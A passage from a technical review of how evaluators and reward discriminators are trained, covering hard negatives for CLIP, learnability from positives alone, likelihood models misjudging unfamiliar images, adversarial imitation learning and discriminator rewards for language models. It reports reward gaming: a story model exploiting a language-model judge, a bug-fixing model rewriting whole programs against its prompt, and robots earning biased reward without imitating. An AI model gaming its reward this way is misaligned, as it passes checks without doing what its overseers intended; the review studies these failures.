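DAC-LLM again did best on the test without hard positives and badly on the test with them. Its score for swaps on SugarCrepe++ was no better than guessing. The noun-phrase method improved on its control by five to six points on SugarCrepe++ but lost 2.4 points on ImageNet. NegCLIP improved on CLIP by more than that on swaps but not at all on replacements, and it lost 7.6 points on ImageNet.

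Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) obtained a different result in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*. They added a false detail, such as "on a skateboard", to a short, true description, such as "a dog". The longer description should score lower. CLIP scored the true description higher only 34.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and NegCLIP did so 53.8% of the time.

Their own method, CS-CLIP, also matches parts of captions to images, but it compares each part with a false version written by a language model, such as "white horse" for "brown horse". It scored 76.4%, compared with 43.8% for ordinary training on COCO. A simpler variant, which did not use altered whole captions, scored 76.2% with the false parts but only 46.0% without them.

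A model could pass this test by giving a lower score to any description with an added detail, which would be another form of oversensitivity. Kargi and colleagues therefore also added true details. CS-CLIP ranked the description with the true detail first, the short one second and the false one last in 58.2% of cases, more often than the models they compared it with. Random guessing would produce this order in 16.7% of cases.

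The two papers don't settle whether hard negatives are necessary. Without hard negatives, Pham and colleagues' method raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's captions with false additions from 87.9% to 94.2%, but Kargi and colleagues found almost no benefit from matching caption parts alone. The two teams used different starting models, training data and tests, and neither tried the other's method.

Kargi and colleagues' results suggest that models learn mainly the kinds of change they see in training. A model trained on whole captions with altered objects and attributes had 36.5% accuracy on false relations, below NegCLIP's 45.5%. Adding captions with altered relations raised accuracy to 82.7%.

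The results also depended on which language model wrote the false details. In the results above, Qwen wrote them for both the training and test captions. When Mistral wrote them for the test instead, CS-CLIP's overall accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. NegCLIP, which had not trained on Qwen's text, fell by a similar amount, from 53.8% to 45.2%, so the drop need not mean that CS-CLIP had learned Qwen's style. A version of CS-CLIP trained on Mistral's text did worse than the Qwen version even on Mistral's test, so Qwen may have written better negatives.

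### Newer tests without text-only cues

Pham and colleagues describe SugarCrepe itself as hackable, and other researchers have looked for stricter ways to remove cues in the text. Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, generate both the captions and the images. A program swaps the colours or positions of objects, so that "a red cube and a blue sphere" becomes "a blue cube and a red sphere". Both captions have the same length and structure. All 20 models they tested, from the CLIP and SigLIP families, had trouble assigning colours and positions to the right objects.

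In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) started from real photographs and balanced their test against three text-only models, which then scored between 48% and 50%. They asked about each object, attribute or relation twice, once in its own short sentence and once in a full caption, and replaced the same word both times to make the false version.

With short sentences, CLIP was right 69.5% of the time and NegCLIP 72.8%, so some of NegCLIP's improvement remains without these text cues. But NegCLIP lost 3.0% of its accuracy when the same details appeared in a full caption, while CLIP lost 2.3%. CE-CLIP, another model trained on hard negatives, lost 3.7%, although it had a higher SugarCrepe score than either. NegCLIP still beat CLIP on full captions, by roughly 71% to 68%, but the gain came from recognising individual details better rather than from combining them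 better. A third model trained on hard negatives, FSC-CLIP, lost less than CLIP did, so this pattern does not hold for all such training.

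## Likelihood models, trained on positives alone, used as judges

Caption models trained on altered captions partly learned to reject any caption that looked altered. A model trained only on positives can't learn this habit, but it also gets no examples showing where the concept ends. Likelihood-based image generators can still produce good samples, but a model used as a judge must also score items it would never produce.

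### Why positives can leave a concept too broad

In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked what a learner with unlimited time can work out from examples. The learner has a list of possible concepts, one of which is right. It receives an endless stream of positives, in which every positive eventually appears, and guesses a concept after each one. It succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on, even if it can't tell when it has reached that point.

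Suppose a machine accepts tickets by number. The possible rules are "only 1", "up to 2", "up to 3" and so on without end, plus "every number". If the true rule is "up to 3" and the learner guesses "every number", no accepted ticket will contradict the guess. A cautious learner could avoid this mistake by always guessing the narrowest rule that fits the accepted tickets. But if the machine accepts every number, this learner will raise its limit forever.

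No cleverer strategy avoids the problem. A teacher can keep showing ticket 1 until the learner guesses "only 1", which it must eventually do because that rule might be true. The teacher then adds ticket 2 and repeats both until the learner guesses "up to 2", and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the right answer is "every number", but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

Labelled negatives solve this. The learner can guess "every number" until it sees a rejected ticket, and then set the limit just below the lowest rejected number. If the true rule is "up to 3", ticket 4 eventually appears as a negative, and the guess is right from then on. Gold proved that a learner can find the right concept in any countable list if every item eventually appears with its correct label. The learner goes through the list in order and drops each concept that disagrees with a label. *Language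 Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains that, with positives alone, the same procedure can get stuck on a concept that is too broad.

The impossibility depends on the list of candidate languages being infinite. With a finite list, positives are eventually enough, but no fixed number of them is guaranteed to be. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a language that contains either all strings of letters or only those of even length. A learner can guess "even" until an odd string appears, but it never knows how much longer to wait for one. Bricman's evaluator is in a weaker position than Gold's learner because its set of positives is fixed.

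### Generating is easier than judging

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main result is that, for any countable list of infinite languages, a learner can learn to *generate* from positives alone, without feedback. It eventually produces only new, correct strings.

Suppose the concept is a sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers that continues upwards forever, and the learner has seen 10 and 16. The spacing must divide 6, so 22, 28 and 34 belong to the sequence whatever the spacing is. The learner can keep producing correct members by adding 6 without ever knowing whether 13 belongs.

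For harder families, their algorithm searches the list for languages that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier language that also fits. These languages form a nested chain, which eventually always includes the true language. The algorithm generates from the last one it has found, which by then is either the true language or part of it. The disadvantage is that its output may come from an increasingly narrow part of the language.

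A generator can therefore avoid doubtful cases such as 13, but a judge has to rule on them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied a judge that must decide whether a language model ever produces false statements. They proved that a detector trained only on true statements can succeed for exactly those families of concepts that Gold's learner can identify from positives. One direction of the proof turns a detector into a learner. The learner drops every concept that a positive contradicts, then runs the detector on each remaining concept as if it were a language model's output, and the detector flags the ones that are too broad.

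Karbasi and colleagues also proved that hallucination detection is always possible if every statement eventually appears with a correct label. The method in their proof checks whether the language model can produce any of the statements labelled false so far, and reports a hallucination if it can. It doesn't need to identify false statements that nobody has labelled. They see the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback, but real feedback covers only a tiny share of possible statements.

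### What a wrong label can do

These guarantees assume correct labels. In the ticket example, suppose the true rule is "up to 3" but ticket 3 is labelled negative. The labels then fit "up to 2" perfectly, and no later example will correct the mistake. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy negatives as an open question, which matters in practice because the search collections described earlier had many mislabelled negatives.

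Wrong positives can be just as harmful. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider concepts that each include every item except one. If all the positives are correct, a learner can find the exception by always guessing the first unseen item on a fixed list. If one positive may be wrong, the exception can appear among the examples. Every item has then appeared, and the examples fit all the concepts equally well.

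The same paper shows that pairs of items can be more robust. Suppose each observation is a pair labeled only as containing one positive and one negative item. Every correct pair contains the exception and wrong pairs don't, so a learner can find the exception despite any finite number of wrong pairs. For other families, however, learning is impossible without knowing which item is positive.

Generation is also sensitive to errors. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) found that a single wrong string can make generation impossible for a family of languages where it would otherwise be possible.

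### Frequencies help, but densities can mislead

The theorems so far ignore how often each example appears, but a likelihood model uses this information. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so giving probability to items that never appear leaves less for those that do. If half of the strings drawn from a language had odd length, 20 even-length strings in a row would occur by chance only about once in a million times, so such a run suggests that the language excludes odd-length strings. But this inference requires knowing roughly how common odd-length strings would be if the language allowed them. Karbasi and colleagues note that their results, including the negative one, also hold for randomly generated examples.

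Real likelihood models can fail as judges in a more surprising way. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a reversible network related to Real NVP, on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. They measured the density it gave to other images, including the photographed house numbers in SVHN, in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density.

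| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 2.389 |
| An image of one constant colour | 0.589 |

The model's training data contained no house numbers, but it assigned them a far higher likelihood than new pictures of the kind it was trained on. The gap was 1.075 bits per colour value, and each image has 3,072 of these values, so the densities differed by a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰.

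The same thing happened with two other kinds of likelihood model and with other pairs of datasets. For instance, a model trained on pictures of clothes assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothes. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

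### Why the house numbers scored higher

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the part of Glow's formula that measures how much the network stretches space. They trained a version that stretched space by the same amount for every image, and the house numbers still scored higher.

Their explanation is that the house numbers have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. Take a Gaussian model with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average log-density on data with mean 0 and variance v is

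$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi) - \tfrac{v}{2}.$$

Under a standard normal model, the average log-likelihood is −1.42 for data that match the model and −1.04 for data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25. The second dataset scores higher because its points lie closer to the model's peak, even though the model describes the first dataset perfectly.

For a general model density p, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the gap between a new dataset q and the training data p* as

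$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}.$$

Here $x_0$ is the mean that the two datasets share, the Σ's are their covariance matrices, and ∇² log p is the curvature of the log-density at that mean. If the log-density curves downwards, as at a peak, the dataset with less variance gets a higher score. Summed over all pixels, the variances of the three colour channels were 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. For the version of Glow with constant stretching, the formula gives SVHN the higher score whatever the network's parameters, which would explain why averaging several models didn't help.

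The approximation is crude, but it implies that moving an image's colours towards grey should raise the likelihood, because it reduces the image's variance. The researchers tested this, and the likelihood rose for both datasets.

A model can have this fault and still generate reasonable images, because a high density at a point doesn't mean that samples land near it. A Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but practically all of its samples lie about 55 standard deviations away. Likelihood training therefore does little to correct a high density in a region so small that it holds almost no probability. Bricman's search for the evaluator's highest-rated input would expose the fault quickly. With this model, the search would probably end at something like a blank image.

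### Adding outside negatives

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tried to correct such models with a short period of training on negatives. They started with PixelCNN++, a likelihood model, trained on CIFAR-10. For two more epochs, they paired CIFAR-10 images with outliers, which were varied small photographs from the web. The added loss for each pair was

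$$\max\{0,\ n + \ell(x_{in}) - \ell(x_{out})\},$$

where ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and n is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the outlier is less likely than the CIFAR-10 image by at least one unit per pixel.

They then tested the model on kinds of image that were not among the outliers. The table shows the AUROC, which is how often the model rated one of these images as less likely than a CIFAR-10 image. Guessing would give 50%.

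| Unfamiliar images | Positives only | With outside negatives |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 15.8% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (other kinds of object) | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| Textures | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Random black-and-white-style noise | 44.2% | 56.5% |
| Average of eight collections | 65.8% | 83.7% |

This is a large improvement on natural negatives the model had never seen, but the model still separated house numbers poorly from CIFAR-10 images. A threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the house numbers would also have rejected 86.9% of real CIFAR-10 images.

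The method also worked on text. Exposure to Wikipedia articles raised the AUROC of a word-level model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, from 81.2% to 99.2%. A character-level model improved less, from 77.5% to 86.3%.

These negatives were photographs from an existing collection and were not chosen for being hard, so they were not adversarial. Hendrycks and colleagues also compared them with negatives from a GAN, but in experiments with image classifiers. The classifiers flagged an image as unfamiliar if they had low confidence in every class. The GAN was trained alongside the classifier to produce images near the classifier's class boundaries.

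| Classifier | No negatives | GAN negatives | GAN negatives, then web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The GAN's images helped by about two points at most, and the photographs added eight or nine more. Hendrycks and colleagues used the GAN's default settings, whereas its inventors had tuned it separately for each kind of unfamiliar image. The comparison may therefore understate how much a GAN can help.

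Source cues also appeared in these experiments. When the researchers made negatives by adding noise to images, a classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at spotting other unfamiliar images. With text, they had to make the negatives more like the positives, because otherwise the network could tell the two apart by superficial cues. Variety also helped a CIFAR-10 classifier, which did clearly better with negatives from 30 kinds of object than from 10. Going from 30 to 50 added almost nothing.

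Weighting the negatives toward difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest unfamiliar images but slightly worsened detection of easy ones such as noise. A learner that concentrates on near misses may neglect obviously wrong items, which an agent could then exploit.

### One likelihood for each class

A generative classifier uses likelihoods differently. It estimates how probable an item would be if it belonged to each class, and picks the class with the best fit. For two equally common classes, Bayes' rule gives

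$$P(\text{cat}\,|\,x) = \frac{p(x\,|\,\text{cat})}{p(x\,|\,\text{cat}) + p(x\,|\,\text{dog})}.$$

A bland image may have a high likelihood under both classes, but comparing the two likelihoods should cancel much of that advantage. The classifier still can't reject an image that belongs to neither class, so it would label a house number as a cat or a dog. It also needs labelled examples of both classes, so separating good behaviour from bad would require examples of bad behaviour.

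The formula has the same form as the one for the best possible discriminator. A generative classifier and an ordinary, discriminative one would therefore give the same answers with unlimited data and flexible enough networks, but they may learn to rely on different features when data is limited.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared the two on five datasets in which a shortcut works for most training examples or for only some sources of data. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and very few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the kind of bird. Camelyon17 has tissue images from three hospitals for training and another for testing. FMoW consists of satellite images from different regions and years, and CivilComments of online comments that may be toxic.

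The image classifier is a single diffusion model trained with the class label as an extra input. To classify an image, the program adds noise to it, uses the model to predict that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest average error. The text classifier is a language model trained on comments that each start with a label. To classify a comment, the program picks the label that makes the comment most probable.

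The table shows accuracy on ordinary test data and on the hard cases, which are either the group with the lowest accuracy or data from a new source. "Best alternative" is the highest hard-case score among four discriminative methods, three of which are designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

| Collection | Ordinary test: standard classifier | Ordinary test: generative | Hard cases: standard classifier | Hard cases: best alternative | Hard cases: generative |
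|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on the hard cases in all five datasets, but by widely varying margins. On CelebA, they scored half a point higher than a method that simply balances the classes. On CivilComments, they scored about three points higher than that method on the hard cases but more than ten points lower on the ordinary test.

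On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers did better on both ordinary and hard cases, and their gain on hard cases was about what the trend among discriminative models would predict from their ordinary accuracy. That gain may come from better generalisation overall rather than from special resistance to shortcuts. On CelebA and CivilComments, they did better on hard cases than discriminative models with the same ordinary accuracy, which is stronger evidence that they learned something different.

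### Isolating the training objective

In the image experiments, the diffusion model had 395 million parameters, against 26 million for the smallest discriminative network. Larger discriminative networks did not close the gap, so size alone probably doesn't explain it. The diffusion model also worked on compressed images from an encoder trained on other data. With a simple encoder fitted only to Waterbirds, accuracy on the hard cases fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above the alternatives. On Camelyon17, the simple encoder did better.

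The text experiment provides a cleaner comparison, because Li and colleagues trained the same network on CivilComments with three different objectives.

| What the network learns to predict | Ordinary test | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to predict the comments helped only if the network also learned how comments with different labels differ and used that to classify them. The 26-point gain overstates the practical advantage, though, because the standard classifier in the earlier table, which had a different architecture, already reached 53.3%.

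Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens after a network finds a shortcut. A discriminative classifier that can label most examples confidently from the shortcut has almost no loss left on them, so it stops learning from them. A generative model still has to predict the rest of each example. The researchers measured the size of the training gradient on CivilComments. In the discriminative model, the gradient from examples that fit the shortcut soon vanished. In the generative model, the gradient stayed about the same size for examples that fit the shortcut and those that didn't, and grew slightly.

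### Costs and exceptions

Classifying an image this way takes a lot of computation. With two classes, the diffusion model runs on 100 noisy copies of the image per class, or 200 times in all, while an ordinary classifier runs once. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation "impractically high". Classifying text takes only one run per class. A larger generative model did better on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a model 5.5 times as large did worse on images from the new hospital, apparently because it overfitted.

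Similar trends appeared on two other image collections. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication for images or text.

Visible flaws in a model's samples are weak evidence that it classifies badly. Early in training on CelebA, the diffusion model's faces had obvious artifacts, but its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was already 90%. Classification depends only on how the likelihoods compare across labels, so adding the same error to every class's likelihood would spoil the samples without changing any decision. The artifacts that Bricman cited as a drawback of GANs would be similarly weak evidence against a generative judge.

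### Reliable cues

Even a model of the whole input gives each feature a weight. Li and colleagues studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class. If the features vary independently within each class, a feature's weight is the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance within a class.

The artificial data have a core feature, which averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a shortcut that indicates the right class 90% of the time. Suppose the shortcut is always 1 or −1. Its class averages are then 0.8 and −0.8, and its variance within a class is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Its weight is the difference between the class averages divided by this variance, 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. The core feature's weight depends on how much that feature varies.

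| Standard deviation of the core feature | Weight of the core feature | Weight of the shortcut | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | 4.4 | Almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 63% |

The classifier almost ignores the shortcut when the core feature is precise, but relies on both when the core feature is noisy. Li and colleagues ran simulations that also included about a thousand irrelevant features. When the standard deviation was 0.15, the generative classifier resisted the shortcut better than logistic regression, a discriminative method. At 0.6, it did worse on both ordinary and hard cases.

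The classifier therefore favours whichever feature is most consistent, which need not be the intended concept. This could be a problem with machine-made negatives. Suppose a generator leaves a trace that shifts some feature by 1 in every negative, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weight of that feature would be 1/0.0025 = 400, more than four times that of even the precise core feature. CelebA does not test this case, because its shortcut fails for the blond men in the training data, whereas a generator's trace might not fail until the negatives come from a different source.

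## Rewards from a discriminator that counts every policy output as negative

The easiest way to keep a reward up to date with an improving policy is to collect a fixed set of good examples, label everything the policy currently does as negative, and train a discriminator to tell the two apart. The discriminator's score is then the policy's reward. Nobody checks the labels, but nearly all of them are correct while the policy is bad. As the policy improves, more of its outputs deserve the positive label but are still labeled negative.

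### Imitating an expert by fooling a discriminator

In imitation learning, a policy learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing a task. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, is likelihood training on positives alone, so the policy learns to give high probability to the action the expert took in each situation. But a small mistake can put the policy in a situation the expert was never in, where it has no example to follow and makes a larger mistake.

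Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed an adversarial alternative, usually known as GAIL:

1. Record the expert's demonstrations as pairs of a state s (the situation) and an action a.
2. Let the current policy act, and record its pairs in the same way.
3. Update a discriminator D(s, a) so that it gives the expert's pairs higher scores and the policy's pairs lower ones.
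4. Give the policy a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)) for each of its pairs, and use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to make well-rewarded actions more likely.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

If training succeeds completely, the policy encounters each state and takes each action as often as the expert does. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the discriminator then outputs ½ in all cases, as a GAN's does.

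Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks, using the same policy network for both. GAIL usually needed far fewer demonstrations. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure walk, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, Reacher.

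This is the kind of controlled comparison Bricman wanted, except that GAIL also practised in the simulator and cloning did not. GAIL practised about as much as the expert policies had needed to learn from the true reward. Two other methods had the same policy network and amount of practice as GAIL, but could only reward weighted combinations of fixed features. GAIL nearly always beat them too, so its flexible discriminator contributed something beyond the practice.

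### Success classifiers

Showing a robot what a finished task looks like is often easier than demonstrating how to do it. Fu, Singh and colleagues developed VICE for this case in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018). Its positive examples are examples of success, such as pictures of a block at its goal, and its negative examples are the states and actions of the current policy. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later used VICE to give robots a reward without hand-written rules.

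Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on the same positives and on negatives from a random policy. They also tried the true reward, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs. The VICE results are for the version that seeks success at every time step.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
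|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking to a goal on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object to a goal | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The fixed classifier failed on the last two tasks. It was not trained on the states that a trained policy reaches, so its scores there were unconstrained. With VICE, any state that wrongly scores high becomes a negative as soon as the policy starts visiting it. VICE also beat the true signal on these two tasks, probably because its score rises gradually as the robot gets closer, while the true signal is 0 until the robot arrives.

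VICE also has some protection against mislabelled negatives. Its discriminator has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a)+\pi(a\,|\,s)},$$

where π is the policy's own probability for the action and $p_\theta$ is the part that learns. As in noise-contrastive estimation, the formula accounts for how often the negatives' source produces an item. D can therefore fall to ½ for a successful action while $p_\theta$ stays high.

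This form has not always worked well. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents with different combinations of settings. They found that including the policy's probability in the discriminator clearly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with an algorithm that reuses old experience. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) took a more direct approach and added queries asking a person to label some of the robot's attempts.

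### When most attempts succeed

If 60% of a policy's attempts succeed, 60% of the negatives are mislabelled. Assume that the discriminator trains on equal numbers of positives and attempts, that all the positives are successes, and that the policy's successes look just like the positives. If a share q of attempts succeed, the best discriminator gives every success a score of 1/(1 + q) and every failure a score of 0.

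| Attempts that succeed | Score of a success | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.39 |

Mislabelling alone does not put failures above successes. When 60% of attempts succeed, a success still scores 0.63 and a failure 0. The greater danger is that the discriminator could reduce its loss further by finding some other difference between the demonstrations and the attempts. The last column shows how much loss it could eliminate this way, measured as the average loss on a positive plus the average loss on a negative for a discriminator that judges only by success.

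At the start, when the policy almost always fails, the discriminator can tell demonstrations from the policy's attempts by checking for success, and it gains little accuracy from using any other feature. Once the policy succeeds 60% of the time, judging by success still classifies every demonstration correctly but only 40% of the attempts, for an accuracy of 70% if there are equal numbers of each. If the demonstrations come from a slightly different camera, judging by camera is 100% accurate. The policy's successes and failures then both score 0, and the reward no longer depends on the task.

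A GAN's generator could remove such a difference because it controls every pixel, but a robot can't change the camera, the lighting or the objects' starting positions.

### Robots and irrelevant blocks

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed that discriminators do use such differences. They trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. With an ordinary GAIL discriminator and an early-stopping rule described below, an arm learned to lift a red block. When the researchers added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task, the average score fell from about 165 out of 200 to about 30.

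The demonstrations differed visibly from the robot's attempts only in where the blocks lay, and the discriminator had memorised the 100 starting arrangements in the demonstrations. To confirm this, Żołna and colleagues started the robot's training attempts from those same arrangements, so that the discriminator could no longer use the positions as a cue. The robot then learned much better. They also collected 25 new demonstrations. As training went on, the discriminator's scores for the old demonstrations approached 1, while it scored the new ones below 0.5, as if the robot had produced them.

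This is stronger evidence of a source cue than the search and caption experiments provided, because the researchers removed the cue without changing the task. Performance was also worse when the gripper's colour differed between the demonstrations and the attempts.

Behavioural cloning did about equally well with and without the extra blocks. It has no discriminator, so it isn't trained to tell the expert's images from the robot's. But it only partly solved the lifting task, and it failed at three harder tasks, including stacking.

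### Restricting the discriminator and correcting the labels

Żołna and colleagues' main remedy restricts what the discriminator may use. They took the first ten frames of each demonstration and each attempt. The arm has barely moved in these frames, so they contain almost no information about how well anyone performs the task. If the discriminator can still tell whose frames they are, it must be using something irrelevant. Whenever its accuracy on them is at least 50%, its training objective becomes

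$$G(\text{all frames}) - G(\text{early frames}),$$

where G is the usual discriminator objective, which training maximises. The second term makes the discriminator worse at recognising the early frames, so it has to unlearn the cue. The designer does not have to know what the cue is, only where to find data with no information about the task.

With this constraint, the robot scored about 180 with the extra blocks present and reached the human demonstrators' level on all four main tasks. The constraint was not enough by itself. When the researchers stopped randomly cropping, rotating and recolouring the images, the score with the extra blocks fell to about 10.

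The early-stopping rule reduces the number of mislabelled negatives. It ends an attempt once the discriminator's score has stayed above that attempt's median for ten steps in a row. A robot that has just lifted the block therefore doesn't add a hundred more frames of success labelled as failure. Stopping by the true reward worked even better, but the discriminator is only needed when the true reward is unavailable.

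*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes a penalty for training on demonstrations pooled from several sources. The penalty favours features whose link to the expert label holds across sources. This would help against the quirks of one source, but not if all the demonstrations differ from the policy's outputs in the same irrelevant way.

A positive-unlabelled loss corrects the labels statistically. It treats the policy's attempts as an unlabelled mixture, with a share η of successes. Let ℓ = −log(1 − D) be the loss for treating an item as negative. If the policy's successes look like the demonstrations, then

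$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{failures}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{policy}[\ell] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{demonstrations}[\ell].$$

With 100 attempts and η = 0.6, the program adds up the loss from labeling all 100 as negatives, then subtracts the loss from labeling 60 demonstrations as negatives. The difference estimates the loss on the 40 failures without anyone having to identify them. If the positives are also weighted by η, the ideal score of a success returns to 1.

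The correction needs a value for η, which changes as the policy improves, and it fails if the discriminator can tell the policy's successes from the demonstrations by some other cue. Orsini and colleagues still found that a fixed value of 0.7 worked well on most of their tasks. They compared this loss with six other ways to restrain a discriminator, and it did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. When a program supplied the demonstrations, a general limit on how steeply the discriminator's output can change did at least as well.

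Discriminators also needed more regularization with human demonstrations, and smaller networks worked better. Orsini and colleagues suggest that discriminators overfit more easily to the quirks of humans than to those of a trained policy. They got the best results by drawing negatives from as large a store of the policy's past attempts as possible, which should reduce the forgetting seen in GANs.

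### Policies that improve without a useful discriminator

A good policy is weak evidence that its discriminator learned the task. Żołna and colleagues tested this with an artificial discriminator that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every robot frame a reward of 0, regardless of how well the task was going. On the plain lifting task, the robot still reached about half the score it got with the constrained discriminator, probably because the learning algorithm also replayed the expert's frames, so the robot could learn which situations led to reward. The robot learned nothing on the version of the task with the extra blocks.

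Orsini and colleagues found another way for this to happen. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, and in five of their ten tasks an attempt ends early if the robot falls over or drops an object. If the discriminator outputs ½ no matter what the robot does, each step earns log 2, or about 0.69. A robot that stays up for 1,000 steps then collects 693 points, compared with 69 for one that falls after 100 steps. The robot learns not to fall, which looks like successful imitation.

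On these tasks, that reward did much better than the alternatives. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the setup so that the robot no longer lost reward by ending early. They concluded that much of the learning had come from the bias in the reward, not from imitation.

### Adding a discriminator to checkable rewards for language models

Developers often train language models with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The model then learns to pass, but not necessarily in the way a person would want. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiplied such a reward by the score of a discriminator that compares the model's outputs with demonstrations:

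$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the check}] \times D.$$

Only outputs that pass the check serve as negatives. The check covers correctness, and the discriminator is supposed to learn everything else that distinguishes the demonstrations. If it were supposed to learn correctness, all its negatives would be mislabelled, because they have all passed the check. A score of ½ is harmless under this arrangement. If the discriminator can no longer tell policy outputs from demonstrations, every passing output receives ½ and every failing one still receives 0, so training continues on the check alone.

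The table shows the three tasks, with the model's score before this training and after it.

| Task | Check | Demonstrations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Tests of the code | Human fixes | 50% | 65% |
| Writing stories | A language model prefers the story to a human one | Human stories | 2% | 22% |
| Number puzzles | Tests that the model is able to edit | Answers by the model o4-mini | 20% | 60% |

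On bug fixing, a model trained only on the check was about as accurate as one trained with both the check and the discriminator, but it tended to rewrite programs from scratch even though it was prompted not to. With the discriminator added, the model's edits were about as small as human ones. Training on the discriminator's score alone also gave small edits but did not improve accuracy. So the discriminator learned the style of human fixes, and the gain in correctness came from the check. Damani and colleagues did not test whether the discriminator would accept a small, correct fix by a different model. That test would help separate style from authorship.

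**Stories.** The check was itself a language model's opinion, so it was open to gaming. After training on that opinion alone, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. The discriminator kept the stories much closer to human ones for a slightly lower win rate. (A different language model judged the win rates in the table.)

When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The policy responded by changing how long its stories were, and their length swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues fixed this by showing the discriminator only short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. Like the early-frame constraint, this limits which cues the discriminator can use, but the designer has to decide in advance what matters. The researchers also measured how close the policy's stories were to human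 ones, using features such as genre, tone and pacing, which overlap with the contents of the descriptions.

Further likelihood training on the human stories lowered the win rate, because the generated stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops. Training the model on the discriminator's score alone raised the win rate slightly and kept the generated stories close to human ones.

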